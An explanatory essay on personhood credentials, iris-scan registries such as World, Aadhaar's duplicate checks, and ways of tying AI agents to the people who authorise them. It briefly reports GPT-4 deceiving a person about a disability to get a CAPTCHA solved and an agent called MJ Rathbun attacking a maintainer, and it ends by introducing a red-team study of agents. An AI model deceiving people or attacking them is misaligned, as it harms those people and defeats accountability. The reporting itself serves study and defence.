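In the calculation, a service can replace its own name with a narrower one, such as the name of a single vote. Semaphore, a protocol for anonymous voting and messaging, lets the organisers of a vote choose the value that is combined with the voter's private key. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025), a design for electronic voting, uses an identifier for the election as this value. If the moderators used "Mill Street vote" instead of the forum's name, Rosa could still vote only once, but they could not connect her vote with her forum account.

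Adler and colleagues suggest that some websites might allow each person a few unlinked accounts, perhaps three. To do this, the phone includes a counter, i, when it computes the code P = H(s, service, i), and proves that i is 1, 2 or 3 without revealing which. A fourth account would have to reuse a code. Adding the date to the hash would let a site limit each person to, say, a hundred posts a day.

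**Banning someone nobody can name.** With one fixed code per person, the forum can ban Rosa by blocking 4821. Green describes a method for websites that don't want to recognise their visitors. The website sends a new random number at each visit, and the visitor's phone combines it with the secret to produce a code. If the visitor posts spam, the website adds the number and the code to a public banlist. Everyone who comes later has to prove that their secret would not have produced any code on the list. The website never learns who the spammer was. But the work grows with the list, so after 500 bans every visitor has to prove about 500 extra statements.

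When Rosa drops her phone in the river, the library can't cancel her key, because it doesn't know which one on the list is hers. If it gives her a new credential anyway, anyone can get two by pretending to have lost a phone. If it records who owns each key, it can cancel the right one, but it then holds more information about her. Adler and colleagues suggest compromises such as back-up codes and short expiry periods. If every credential lasted three months, Rosa would wait at most three months for a new one.

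With short expiry periods, people would also get new secrets often, and each new secret produces a new code on the forum. A banned member could therefore come back after each renewal, and an honest one could open a second account. The forum could stop people from accumulating accounts by closing any that were not renewed, but its bans would still expire with the old credentials.

### A thousand sockpuppets

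Suppose the developer now wants 1,000 sockpuppets, with AI writing all their posts. If the forum checks phone numbers, the accounts will cost about $260 at the average American price. If it requires a credential from the library, the developer can open only one account. Each of the other 999 needs a credential that a different person has to collect at the library, and AI can't do that for them.

The developer could still steal credentials, deceive the librarians or pay residents to lend theirs. Adler and colleagues expect bought credentials to be expensive, because there are few of them and someone who sells their only one has to do without it. That is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than measured prices, and a resident who never uses the forum might sell cheaply.

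Credentials also make bans harder to evade. If the moderators caught sixty fake accounts a week, the developer could buy phone numbers to replace them for about $16. If accounts instead required credentials that didn't expire during the year, the developer would use up 3,120 people's credentials in twelve months, almost eight times the forum's membership.

A person can open more accounts if the forum accepts more than one issuer. A resident with credentials from the library, the county and a university has three unrelated secrets, so the forum can't tell that the three codes belong to one person.

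| Issuers accepted | Most accounts per person | People needed for 1,000 sockpuppets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 334 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

Adler and colleagues accept this weakness, arguing that a limit of three credentials per person is not ideal but far better than letting someone have a hundred. That limit is reasonable for a discussion but less so for a close vote, where ten residents with three credentials each could cast thirty votes, enough to overturn a majority of fifteen.

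The table also assumes that every issuer enforces its limit. If the university gives credentials to anyone who asks, the developer can get all 1,000 there, however strict the library is. Adding an issuer can therefore never tighten the forum's limit.

The argument for several issuers is that a single one would hold too much power and exclude some people. Residents who distrust its methods, or whom it turns away, couldn't take part at all. Losing a credential is also more serious if no other issuer can replace it. DiResta likewise argues that no document, body scan or device should be the only way to be recognized as a person.

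Adler and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the overlap. A service could choose issuers whose members are mostly different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also find a private way to check whether someone has already used that card with another issuer.

### What would services do with the credential?

A website could admit users without a credential but label verified accounts, rank their posts higher or let readers hide unverified ones. This would make sockpuppets less effective, but would not remove AI from the conversation. The developer could still have one verified account called Tom Berg and let an AI agent write all its posts. Adler and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a swindler hands a single verified dating profile to an agent. The swindler can still deceive people, but with one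 profile instead of hundreds.

The credential helps against bots mainly by letting services enforce limits and suspensions. Companies that offer one free trial per customer could refuse a second to the same person, and ticket sellers could limit how many seats one buyer takes. Neither would need to know the customer's name to do this.

The credential could also help expose agents that hide whom they serve. Suppose Rosa auctions an old oven, and one buyer sends five agents to make very low offers so that she will think it is worth little. If each agent had to present a code derived from the credential of the person it serves, the auction site would see that all five codes were the same. It could warn Rosa without knowing who the buyer was.

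Adler and colleagues think this could work even if credentials were voluntary. Honest people would want their agents to show one, and others would become suspicious of agents that didn't. But that suspicion is fair only where honest people can easily get a credential. Otherwise, an agent without one may belong to a scammer or to someone no issuer would enrol.

### Why not use puzzles or passports?

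CAPTCHAs were unreliable even before AI could solve them, because bot operators could pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each one. Adler and colleagues also recount a test in which GPT-4, which could not yet see images, pretended to have a disability to persuade a person to solve one for it. Website owners can make the puzzles harder, but as AI improves, puzzles hard enough to stop it will shut out more people too. A personhood credential does not depend on people being better than AI at some online task. It also lets a website count the people using it, which a CAPTCHA can't do.

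Websites could also count people by checking passports, but a thief who broke into the Mill Street forum's database would then get 400 people's names and passport photographs. With personhood credentials, the thief would get whatever members had written and a list of codes that are useless elsewhere.

However, the credential does not improve the identity check. If the library enrols people online from a selfie and a photograph of a licence, a deepfake that could fool a bank could fool the library too. But a person can use the result of one check on many websites, which makes it more practical to require a careful check in person.

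Adler and colleagues present the credential as an addition to existing defences. The credential doesn't stop websites from tracking people by other means. If Rosa gives the forum and the newspaper the same email address, the two sites can connect her accounts without breaking any cryptography. They may also be able to connect them using details of her browser.

### A person, but which person?

DiResta distinguishes personhood credentials from digital IDs, which establish a person's legal identity. Estonia's national identity card, for example, is a digital ID that lets people sign contracts online and is not meant to hide who signed.

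| Situation | With a personhood credential | With a digital ID |
|---|---|---|
| The developer opens sixty accounts | One account per issuer | One account, if each person has one ID |
| The developer opens an account as "Rosa Lind" | Accepted, because the developer is a person | Refused, if the forum compares the names |
| A dissident wants to post anonymously | Possible | The website learns the dissident's name |

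A personhood credential would not have protected Arup, because the criminals who impersonated its finance chief were presumably people and could have enrolled like anyone else.

Adler and colleagues describe how the credential could still deter impersonators indirectly. They imagine a company that makes video avatars and allows each customer only a few. A customer who uses one to impersonate a stranger has fewer left and, if caught, can't simply open a new account. That might deter someone who wants to run hundreds of small frauds, but it would hardly deter someone who expects to make millions from a single call.

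To expose the false Rosa, her neighbours need evidence that connects the real account to the woman in the bakery. She could sign her posts so that they can check them with a key she gave them in person, or combine the personhood credential with another that contains her name. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds credentials that people issue to one another as a record of reputation and real-world dealings. The miller might certify ten years of flour sales to Rosa, and a new account in her name would have no similar record.

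### What AI must not be able to do

The proposal by Adler and colleagues assumes that AI can't convincingly pass as a person offline and can't break the best cryptography.

An offline check at enrolment keeps out AI agents, assuming they can't pass as people offline. An agent can write to the library as Tom Berg, but it can't walk in and have the librarian compare its face with the photo on a licence. This protection fails if the issuer drops the offline check or accepts documents from another body that has dropped it.

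The security of everything that happens afterwards depends on the cryptographic assumption. If an AI could forge the zero-knowledge proofs, it could open accounts without any credential. If it could work out private keys from the public keys on the library's list, it could also link people to accounts they had already opened. Anyone with Rosa's private key could compute H(s, service) for every website and find all the accounts she had ever opened with her credential.

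Even if AI can do none of this, people can defeat the system for it. A resident can enrol honestly and then let an AI agent use the phone, and a corrupt librarian can list keys that belong to nobody.

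## Could everyone on Earth be given a human anchor?

The Mill Street library can enrol its town because most residents have a driving licence and can walk to the desk. A worldwide system would also have to enrol people who have no documents and live days' travel from any desk. To stop people from enrolling twice, it would have to detect when an applicant in Nairobi had already enrolled in Lima. How well it could do this depends on what it uses to tell people apart.

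### Papers, bodies, friends and meetings

An issuer can base a human anchor on government records, biometrics, the word of other people, or attendance at a meeting.

| Basis | Why it is hard to multiply | Who may miss out | Main problem worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | States try to give each person one legal identity | People without documents | Countries' records don't match up |
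| Biometrics | Each person has one face and at most two irises | People whose bodies a scanner can't read | Mistakes increase with the number enrolled |
| Vouching | Existing members have to know the newcomer | Newcomers and isolated people | False members can vouch for each other |
| Meetings | Nobody can be in two places at once | People who are ill, working or far away | Everybody has to meet at the same time |

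Government records already cover the most people. The World Bank's *Global Dataset* lists at least 132 countries whose ID systems allow some form of in-person digital identity check. About 635 million people live in countries whose systems don't allow this.

The European Union is building on its members' records with a law that requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app for storing and showing official credentials, by the end of 2026. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for AI agents, notes that the wallet is designed for citizens, though its cryptography could later help people authorise agents. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the wallet could reach far more people than any existing personhood credential.

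But people don't have to use the wallets that the law requires governments to offer, so meeting the deadline would not by itself create millions of users. A wallet that proves someone's name or age would also need to give each person a single pseudonym at each website before it could serve as a personhood credential. Even then, a citizen of two member states might be able to get two wallets.

Combining the records of every country would be harder. WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* ("PoP" is proof of personhood), which reproduces part of a white paper by the iris-scanning project World, explains why. People move house and replace their passports, and each new passport has a new number. The details that stay the same are often shared by many people. Software that looks for the same person in two countries' records would therefore reject some honest applicants and miss some duplicates. The difficulty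 is real, although World benefits from this argument because it offers an alternative to documents.

Vouching needs neither documents nor scanners. But as Douceur showed, a cheat who gets a few false members accepted can use them to admit more. A cheat with two separate groups of friends could also ask each group to vouch for a different name, and every friend would believe they were vouching for a real person.

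Meetings such as pseudonym parties prevent this. Encointer, a small system that began in Zurich, uses them to distribute a local digital currency. Its software assigns participants to small groups at random, the groups all meet at the same time, and the members confirm who is there. Nobody has to provide a passport or a fingerprint. This can work for a neighbourhood, but if everyone on Earth took part in groups of ten, 800 million groups would have to meet at once, and again whenever the credentials expired.

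### World's iris scans

World, which launched as Worldcoin, is the most ambitious attempt to give everyone a biometric credential. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it. According to WorldDAO's *World ID Implementing PoP at Scale*, the hardest part of the project is making sure that each person gets exactly one credential.

To enrol, a person visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their face and irises (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, has a fine texture that differs from person to person. According to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, the Orb's software applies filters that measure this texture at many points and at several scales, then records the results as an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. Changes in lighting or slight blur alter few of these digits.

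Servers then compare the new code with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Two photographs of the same eye give codes that differ in relatively few places, while codes from different eyes differ in about half. If the new code is different enough from all the others, the person gets a World ID. A signed copy of the Orb's image stays on their phone for later checks, such as confirming that the same face is on a video call.

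World's parent company, Tools for Humanity, originally ran the comparisons alone, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. In 2025 World introduced a system in which several computers jointly compare encrypted codes. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the outside participants as the company Nethermind, two universities in Germany and South Korea, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The computers produce only a yes or no, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, whereas the previous version also revealed how closely two codes matched.

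World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. The company counted about 17.9 million in April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, as Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports. Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World, put the total at more than 18 million by July. That is about one person in 450 worldwide.

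Some of World's larger figures include people who have never visited an Orb. Eightco also says that more than 39 million people have "joined" the network, but over half of them have not had their eyes scanned. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found the same gap in April 2025, when World had issued 26.1 million IDs but verified only 12.35 million people.

World verified about 8 million people in the eighteen months to July 2026. At that rate, it would take more than 180 years to reach its goal of a billion. About 11 million babies are born every month, so World isn't keeping up with births.

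One obstacle is that people have to get to an Orb. World made its app available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but users still need an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). World is adding Orbs in large American cities and offering to install them in offices, where employees could enrol to prove on Zoom that they are not deepfakes.

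People also need a reason to enrol, and World's early growth relied on paying them. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reports that World recruited heavily in poorer countries, offering cryptocurrency in return for a scan. Some of the 18 million may have wanted the money more than the credential, so the total is weak evidence of how many would enrol without payment. At least ten countries have banned or investigated the project.

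### When the system mistakes one person for another

Even if everyone could reach an Orb, the uniqueness check might reject people who had never enrolled. Suppose each comparison between two different people has a probability f of wrongly finding a match. If N people have already enrolled, the software makes N comparisons for the next person. That person passes only if every one of them is correct, which has a probability of (1 − f)^N. The probability of wrongly rejecting a new person is therefore:

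1 − (1 − f)^N

| Chance of a wrong match in one comparison | New person wrongly rejected, 1 billion enrolled | New person wrongly rejected, 8 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 63% | 99.97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Once a billion people are enrolled, checking a newcomer against all of them at an error rate of one in a billion per comparison would produce one wrong match on average, so most newcomers would be rejected. At one in a trillion, the billionth person would have a one in a thousand chance of being wrongly rejected. The system would still have wrongly rejected about 500,000 people by then, and about 32 million by the time it had enrolled everyone on Earth.

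World's white paper discusses three estimates of how accurate iris recognition is for one eye: one from the computer scientist John Daugman, one from an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC, and World's own cautious guess at the start of the project. World could reject people if either eye matched someone else's, but WorldDAO reports that this would stop working after only a few million users. The white paper concludes that World must reject people only if both eyes match the same other person's.

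If errors in one eye are independent of errors in the other, requiring two matches has these effects:

| Estimate | Wrong match, one eye | Wrong match, both eyes | New person wrongly rejected, 1 billion enrolled | Returning person not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's early guess | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Daugman | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 83 trillion | 0.001% | 0.03% |
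| NEC | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 trillion | 0.00001% | 8.8% |

The last column matters for stopping cheats. If the developer from Mill Street goes back to an Orb under another name, the system has to recognise both eyes. NEC's algorithm would almost never reject an honest newcomer at these settings, but it would give the developer a second credential about once in eleven attempts. Unlike the risk of wrongly rejecting honest people, this risk doesn't grow with the number enrolled, because only the developer's own earlier code can expose the fraud.

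By World's own assessment in the white paper, its algorithm performed about as well as Daugman estimated. An independent test was less encouraging. In 2018 NIST tested iris software on a database of 160,000 people, set to wrongly match one newcomer in a thousand. The best algorithm failed to recognise about one enrolled person in 150, whereas Daugman's figure for one eye is about one in 7,000. However, NIST did not test the Orb, and World says the Orb's images have more than ten times the resolution of a typical iris scanner's.

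### Why irises rather than faces?

A face is easier to photograph than an iris, but too many faces look alike. Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares this to the birthday problem. In a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Good face recognition software wrongly matches about one pair of people in a thousand, so in a group of 38 people, which forms 703 pairs, at least one wrong match is more likely than not. Face recognition can't tell identical twins apart, who make up about 1% of people, but their irises differ as much as those of strangers.

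Daugman, who developed the standard method of iris recognition, compares an iris code to a series of coin tosses. The code has 2,048 digits, but neighbouring digits often agree, so the code is only about as random as 245 independent tosses. If two people each toss a coin 245 times, they will probably disagree on about half the tosses. The chance that they disagree on fewer than 30% is less than one in a billion. Software can therefore accept two codes as coming from the same eye even if a poor photograph has changed nearly a third of the digits.

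NIST researchers tested this theory with 1.2 trillion comparisons between two groups of people who lived so far apart that nobody was likely to be in both. Daugman had predicted one wrong match in 137 million comparisons if the software accepted up to 31% disagreement, and NIST found one in 165 million. Wrong matches become almost ten times rarer with each percentage point the limit is lowered. The software then misses more genuine matches, but NIST's results suggest that wrong matches can become at least 10,000 times rarer before the misses double.

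Daugman calculates that if both eyes have to match with no more than 29% disagreement, there would probably be no wrong matches among 12 billion people. This requires an error rate of about one in 100 billion billion. A trillion comparisons would be too few to measure a rate that low, so the calculation combines the measured error rate for one eye with evidence that a person's two irises are almost independent. This is good evidence that irises vary enough to tell everyone apart, but it doesn't guarantee that an Orb in a busy shopping centre will photograph them well enough.

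### India's experience

India has already checked more than a billion people for duplicate enrolments. Its Aadhaar programme gives residents an identity number after recording their fingerprints and irises. Many people wanted a second number because it could bring a second set of welfare payments, so the authorities compared each applicant with everyone already enrolled.

When the database held 84 million people, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the programme, estimated that the check wrongly matched 0.057% of new applicants. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, applied the formula above to the system's specified error rate and calculated that the figure should have been less than 0.01%.

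The 0.057% figure implies roughly one error per 146 billion comparisons. If that rate stayed the same, the system would wrongly match about 0.7% of applicants once a billion people had enrolled, and about 1% at 1.4 billion. Over the whole programme, it would wrongly match nearly 7 million people. The real number may be lower, since the UIDAI could have improved its software as the database grew.

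People wrongly matched to someone else's record were not necessarily refused, because officials could compare names, addresses and photographs to decide whether the two records belonged to the same person. Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* reported that at a million enrolments a day, officials would have to review about 570 cases by hand. An issuer that deliberately avoids collecting names and addresses would find wrong matches harder to correct.

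The check also missed about one in 2,900 duplicates (0.035%), according to UIDAI (2012). But Moneylife's *Aadhaar Database Continues To Have Faulty Biometrics, Unpaired Documents* reports that in 2019 the agency told India's state auditor that accuracy could be worse for people with poor biometrics, and that some of them might get several numbers.

### Who would be left out?

The UIDAI could not record usable biometrics for 0.14% of applicants, so officials dealt with them manually. The same proportion of eight billion people would be about 11 million. An issuer would have to enrol them another way without letting cheats such as the developer skip the scan by claiming to have unreadable eyes.

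Some people can enrol but have trouble using their biometrics afterwards. In 2019–20, only 74% to 76% of Aadhaar fingerprint checks succeeded, though the UIDAI said people who failed at first might succeed when they tried again. A failure can be serious for someone who needs the check to collect a benefit. World reduces this problem by letting people use a credential on their phone instead of scanning their eyes every time, but this excludes people without a suitable phone.

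Requiring both irises to match also creates a problem for people with only one readable eye. At Daugman's error rate for a single eye, such a person would already have an 86% chance of wrongly matching one of World's 18 million users. The issuer could require a closer match for these people, but it would then miss more duplicates among them.

Errors may not be spread evenly among ethnic groups either. Daugman reports that an iris code is as random as about 225 coin tosses in some groups and 265 in others. The figure is 228 in a West African sample, because dark pigment tends to give the iris a coarser texture. Daugman's figures imply that at one strict setting, two people from a group at the bottom of this range are nearly 60 times as likely to match by mistake as two people from a group at the top. Checking both eyes with a strict limit could still make the risk tiny for everybody. But an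 issuer that published only an average error rate could hide a much higher rate in one region.

Biometrics do have an important advantage over government records, because hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. An Orb can scan a refugee whose passport burned, or someone whose birth nobody registered. World's white paper gives this as a reason not to base a global system on documents. But many people without documents also live far from an Orb or don't own a smartphone, so iris scans would reach only some of the people whom documents exclude.

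### Does the world need one registry?

Suppose Kenya and Peru each had a registry that never gave the same person two credentials. Someone could still enrol once in each country unless the two registries compared applicants. A worldwide limit of one credential per person would therefore require either a single registry or data sharing among all registries.

Cryptography can change who can read the data, but it doesn't remove this requirement. World divides the work of comparing iris codes among several institutions, so no single institution needs to hold the whole registry in readable form. It is still one registry, and every new code must be checked against all the others. Countries could use similar methods to compare their registries without revealing the contents to each other, but they would have to collect compatible biometrics and agree to answer one another's queries.

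Adler and colleagues would accept several separate issuers instead, and many services don't need a worldwide limit. For example, the Mill Street moderators aren't affected if Rosa also has a credential in Lima, as long as they don't accept Lima credentials.

Local registries can also work with much less accurate biometrics. At one wrong match per million comparisons, a system with a billion people enrolled would reject practically every newcomer. A town registry with 5,000 people enrolled would wrongly match only about 0.5% of newcomers, and a librarian could sort out those cases in person.

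Whether local credentials are enough depends on what people get by enrolling. A global social network would have to accept credentials from many issuers, but it could probably tolerate a few extra accounts per person. World, however, began as a plan to give cryptocurrency to everyone who enrolled. A scheme like that pays people for every extra identity, so it needs a worldwide limit on identities much more than a discussion forum does. Most websites are closer to the forum, so the case for a single global registry is weak unless the goal is to hold a global vote or pay everyone on Earth.

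### The computing cost

A global registry would also need a great deal of computing power. World's system can make 50 million comparisons a second, so it can compare one new person with 18 million others in less than half a second, but comparing that person with eight billion would take 160 seconds. Enrolling everyone on Earth would require about 32 billion billion comparisons, which would take the present system roughly 20,000 years.

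The work is easy to divide, so a thousand copies of the system could finish in about 20 years. Each institution's part of the system runs on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a thousand copies would need tens of thousands of chips. That would be expensive but possible, and faster methods would reduce the number. Persuading eight billion people to visit an Orb looks much harder.

People would enrol only once, but they and their agents might have to prove something many times a day. Otsuka and colleagues consider what would happen if every AI agent were checked cryptographically each time it contacted a website, a tool or another agent. They report that nobody has measured how much energy this would use for large numbers of agents, so nobody can yet tell whether it would be sustainable "at planetary scale". They argue that engineers should treat energy use as a limit on the design from the start,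 rather than expect faster chips to solve the problem, as they usually do.

The number of agents could be very large. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of business computer systems that found 144 machine identities for every human one, although most of those belong to ordinary software. If every agent had to check every other agent, the work would grow with the square of their number. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. That is a worst case, since Rosa's agent may deal with a miller and a bank but has no reason to contact every other agent. The workload would still be high if each agent made thousands of requests a day and had to produce a new proof for each one.

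World ID's use so far is a poor guide to that load. According to Eightco, World's users made more than 475 million proofs in the first three years, or about five a second. If eight billion people each made one proof a day, the rate would be about 93,000 a second, not counting proofs made by their agents.

Otsuka and colleagues suggest studying which checks could be combined, done at random, or made to cover many actions without weakening security. World already does something like this on Zoom, where one check keeps a "Human" badge on an account for 24 hours. Torpey reports that employers can extend this to 30 days. A longer period requires fewer checks but gives anyone who takes over the account more time to use the badge.

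## How can an AI agent be tied to the person it acts for?

The miller receives an order for 200 kilograms of flour from Rosa Lind's account. A few years ago, either Rosa or a thief would have placed it. Now it may come from an AI agent that Rosa has allowed to use her account to keep the bakery stocked.

Millions of people have set up agents of this kind. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts its user connects. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half. Some of them may never let Muse spend money, but websites can no longer assume that software using a person's account lacks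 that person's permission.

If the miller's website blocks all software, the miller loses Rosa's order. If the site accepts anyone with her password, it also accepts a thief's agent. The miller needs to know who authorized an agent and what that person authorized it to do.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the missing connection identity binding, which means confirming who someone is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the number plate that connects a car to its driver through a registry. The identity need not be public. A service might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while a court could find out which person. If Rosa later refused to pay for the flour, the link would help the miller prove that the agent had made the contract on her behalf.

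### Granting limited authority

Rosa could give the agent her password. The miller's server would then record every order as hers, and nobody could tell later which ones she had placed herself. The agent could also do anything she could, including changing the password. Many organisations are almost as careless. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of them treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys.

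Delegation lets Rosa keep the password to herself. It can use OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites already rely on when people log in through another company's account:

1. Rosa logs in herself and chooses what the agent may do.
2. The service issues a token, a piece of data that acts as a permit. One field names Rosa, whose authority the agent is using, and another names the agent.
3. The agent presents the token with each request.
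4. The server checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers the request.
5. Rosa can cancel the token at any time without changing her password.

An agent may pass part of its job to another agent. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, proposes rules for this. The first grant of authority must come from a person or an organisation, and each later grant must be narrower than the one before.

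Suppose Rosa's shopping agent finds the flour and leaves the payment to a second agent.

| From | To | What the grant allows | Most it can spend | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Shopping agent | Buying baking supplies from three suppliers | $300 | Friday |
| Shopping agent | Payment agent | Paying the miller for flour | $240 | Tonight |

The shopping agent compares the three suppliers and agrees on a price of $228 with the miller. It signs the second grant, attaches Rosa's, and sends both to the payment agent, which presents them to Rosa's bank. The bank checks that Rosa signed the first grant and that the agent named in it signed the second. It also checks that the second grant allows nothing that Rosa's did not, and that both allow a payment of $228 to the miller tonight. If every check passes, the bank pays and records the names of Rosa and both agents.

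If the miller's invoice came to $260, the bank would refuse to pay it, even though Rosa's own limit was $300. If the shopping agent had tried to pass on a limit of $500, the bank would have rejected the second grant altogether. Writing S₁ for everything that Rosa allows, S₂ for everything that the shopping agent passes on, and so on, the rule is:

S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃ ...

However many agents are involved, the last one can't do anything that Rosa did not allow the first one to do.

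The rule applies to each chain of grants separately, so it doesn't limit the total spent across chains. If the shopping agent gave ten payment agents $240 each, every grant would be narrower than Rosa's, but the ten agents could together spend $2,400. To enforce her limit, the bank would also have to keep a running total of spending under her original grant.

A grant also can't fully express what Rosa wants. If the agent spends $228 on rye flour when she needed wheat, the signatures are still valid and the purchase is within the limits. Otsuka and colleagues write that no existing technology solves the problem of checking an agent's actions against its user's intentions. Rosa could approve each step herself, but they doubt that people could review requests as fast as software makes them.

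Delegation also depends on the service already knowing who Rosa is. The Mill Street developer could open sixty accounts under sixty invented names and have each one authorise an agent. Each chain of grants would be valid, even though the person it led back to didn't exist.

### Counting the people behind agents

World, the iris-scanning project, launched AgentKit in March 2026 to connect agents to people it has verified. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, World called uniqueness "the missing piece", because websites need to know that a distinct person is behind an agent without learning who that person is. It cited Moltbook, where it said a small number of people had used many agents to promote particular cryptocurrency tokens.

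*What is AgentKit?* explains how Exa, a search service for AI agents, uses AgentKit. A person with a World ID first registers the agent's wallet in a registry called AgentBook. The wallet holds a key for signing payments and messages. When the agent requests a search without an Exa account, Exa sends a challenge, which the agent signs with this key. Exa verifies the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook to find an anonymous code for the person who registered it. It then checks whether that person has any free searches left that month.

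A person can register one agent or many, as Snow reports, but Exa gives all of one person's agents a shared allowance of 100 free searches a month. If the developer registered sixty agents, they would average fewer than two free searches each. With separate allowances, they would get 6,000 in total. Agents that have used up the allowance, or have no verified person behind them, can still pay for each search.

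AgentKit began as a trial version for developers, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. World later opened it to individuals, who can connect agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, describes a demonstration in which agents found an online shop, applied a discount and ordered one of 500 hats. Each verified person could get one hat, however many agents they sent. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500. The limit apparently worked, but the sale was a weak test because few people would go to much trouble to get a second hat.

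This is close to what Adler and colleagues proposed for exposing the five agents that served one buyer in Rosa's oven auction.

In AgentKit, the signature proves that the agent controls a certain wallet, and the registry shows that a verified person once registered it. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, therefore slightly overstates the case when it tells customers that AgentKit proves "a real human is behind this agent". Rosa might have registered the wallet months ago and forgotten about it, or someone might have stolen the key since. Exa's checks do not establish that she approved a particular search, or even that she knows about it. This hardly matters when only a free search is at stake, but it would matter a great deal if the agent were emptying her bank account.

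In October 2026, World combined AgentKit with its identity app and its check for Zoom calls in a package for banks and other financial companies, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that the package includes liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. A bank has to know which customer an agent is acting for, and it can't learn that from an anonymous code, so the bank would have to link the code to a customer's account and keep a separate record of what the customer had authorised.

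Most people have no World ID, which is a more basic limit. Axios reported in April 2026 that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. About 18 million people are verified, so a shop that accepted only agents registered through AgentKit would turn away most of its customers' agents. Exa avoids this by letting unregistered agents pay.

### Finding the person later

When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, nobody could find out who was responsible for it. If the project had required AgentKit, it could have blocked Rathbun's owner from returning with another agent, but it still wouldn't have known the owner's name.

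Zagarella (2026), in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, proposes tying an agent to a person through an attestation, a signed statement that an identified person passed a live biometric check when they granted authority to the agent. The proposal is one individual's draft and had no formal standing as a standard when it was last revised in August 2026. It expires in February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it.

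When Rosa authorises her shopping agent under this scheme, she also completes a biometric check, perhaps a face scan. The issuer then signs a statement that refers to her identity credential and records when the check took place and how strong it was. The statement also includes a number unique to this authorisation, which prevents anyone from attaching the statement to a different one. It doesn't contain an image or measurements of her face.

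The attestation becomes part of Rosa's grant, and every later grant must keep a reference to it. Removing the reference would break the signatures. When the payment agent asks the bank for $228, the bank looks up the attestation. It refuses the payment if the attestation is missing, false or cancelled, or if Rosa's biometric check was too long before she made the grant.

The bank then records the reference, a short digital fingerprint of the attestation, and whether the attestation was valid at the time. None of these identifies Rosa. If somebody disputes the payment years later, an authorised investigator can find out whose attestation it was. Until then, an auditor can confirm that an accountable person authorised the agent without learning who.

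The draft also allows several people to authorise an agent together. A company could require biometric checks on two of its three directors before an agent made large payments, so an impostor who passed as one director would still need another. If Rosa discovers a problem, she can cancel the attestation. Every grant that depends on it then fails, even if the agents' keys still work.

| | AgentKit | Verified Human Root Attestation |
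|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A distinct, verified person registered the agent's key | An identified person passed a live check when granting authority |
| Who can find out the person's name | The service doesn't learn it | Authorised investigators |
| Agents per person | Any number, but services can make them share one allowance | No limit in the draft |
| Status | In use since March 2026 | An individual's draft, August 2026 |

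The draft would help Mill Street if an agent libelled Rosa, because a court could discover who had authorised it. It would do less against the developer's sixty agents. Each attestation belongs to one grant, and the draft deliberately makes attestations hard to link, so the moderators could receive sixty valid ones without realising they all came from the same person. With AgentKit, the moderators could see that one person was behind all sixty agents, but they couldn't tell a court who that person was.

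The draft leaves others to decide how good the biometric check must be. Zagarella acknowledges that an attestation is only as strong as its issuer's practices. If the issuer made a mistake, every later check in the chain would preserve it.

*Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a record of who authorised an agent, for what, and through which other agents. Anyone could verify this record offline, without a central registry. Dalugoda stated in August 2026 that there was no standard way to keep such records. Another draft circulated through the IETF describes a general design in which every agent's authority begins with a human identity, but it doesn't specify the technical details.

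### Agents that obey the wrong person

These schemes help outsiders identify whom an agent serves, but the agent also has to recognise that person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents email accounts, long-term memories and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to them, often trying to make them misbehave.

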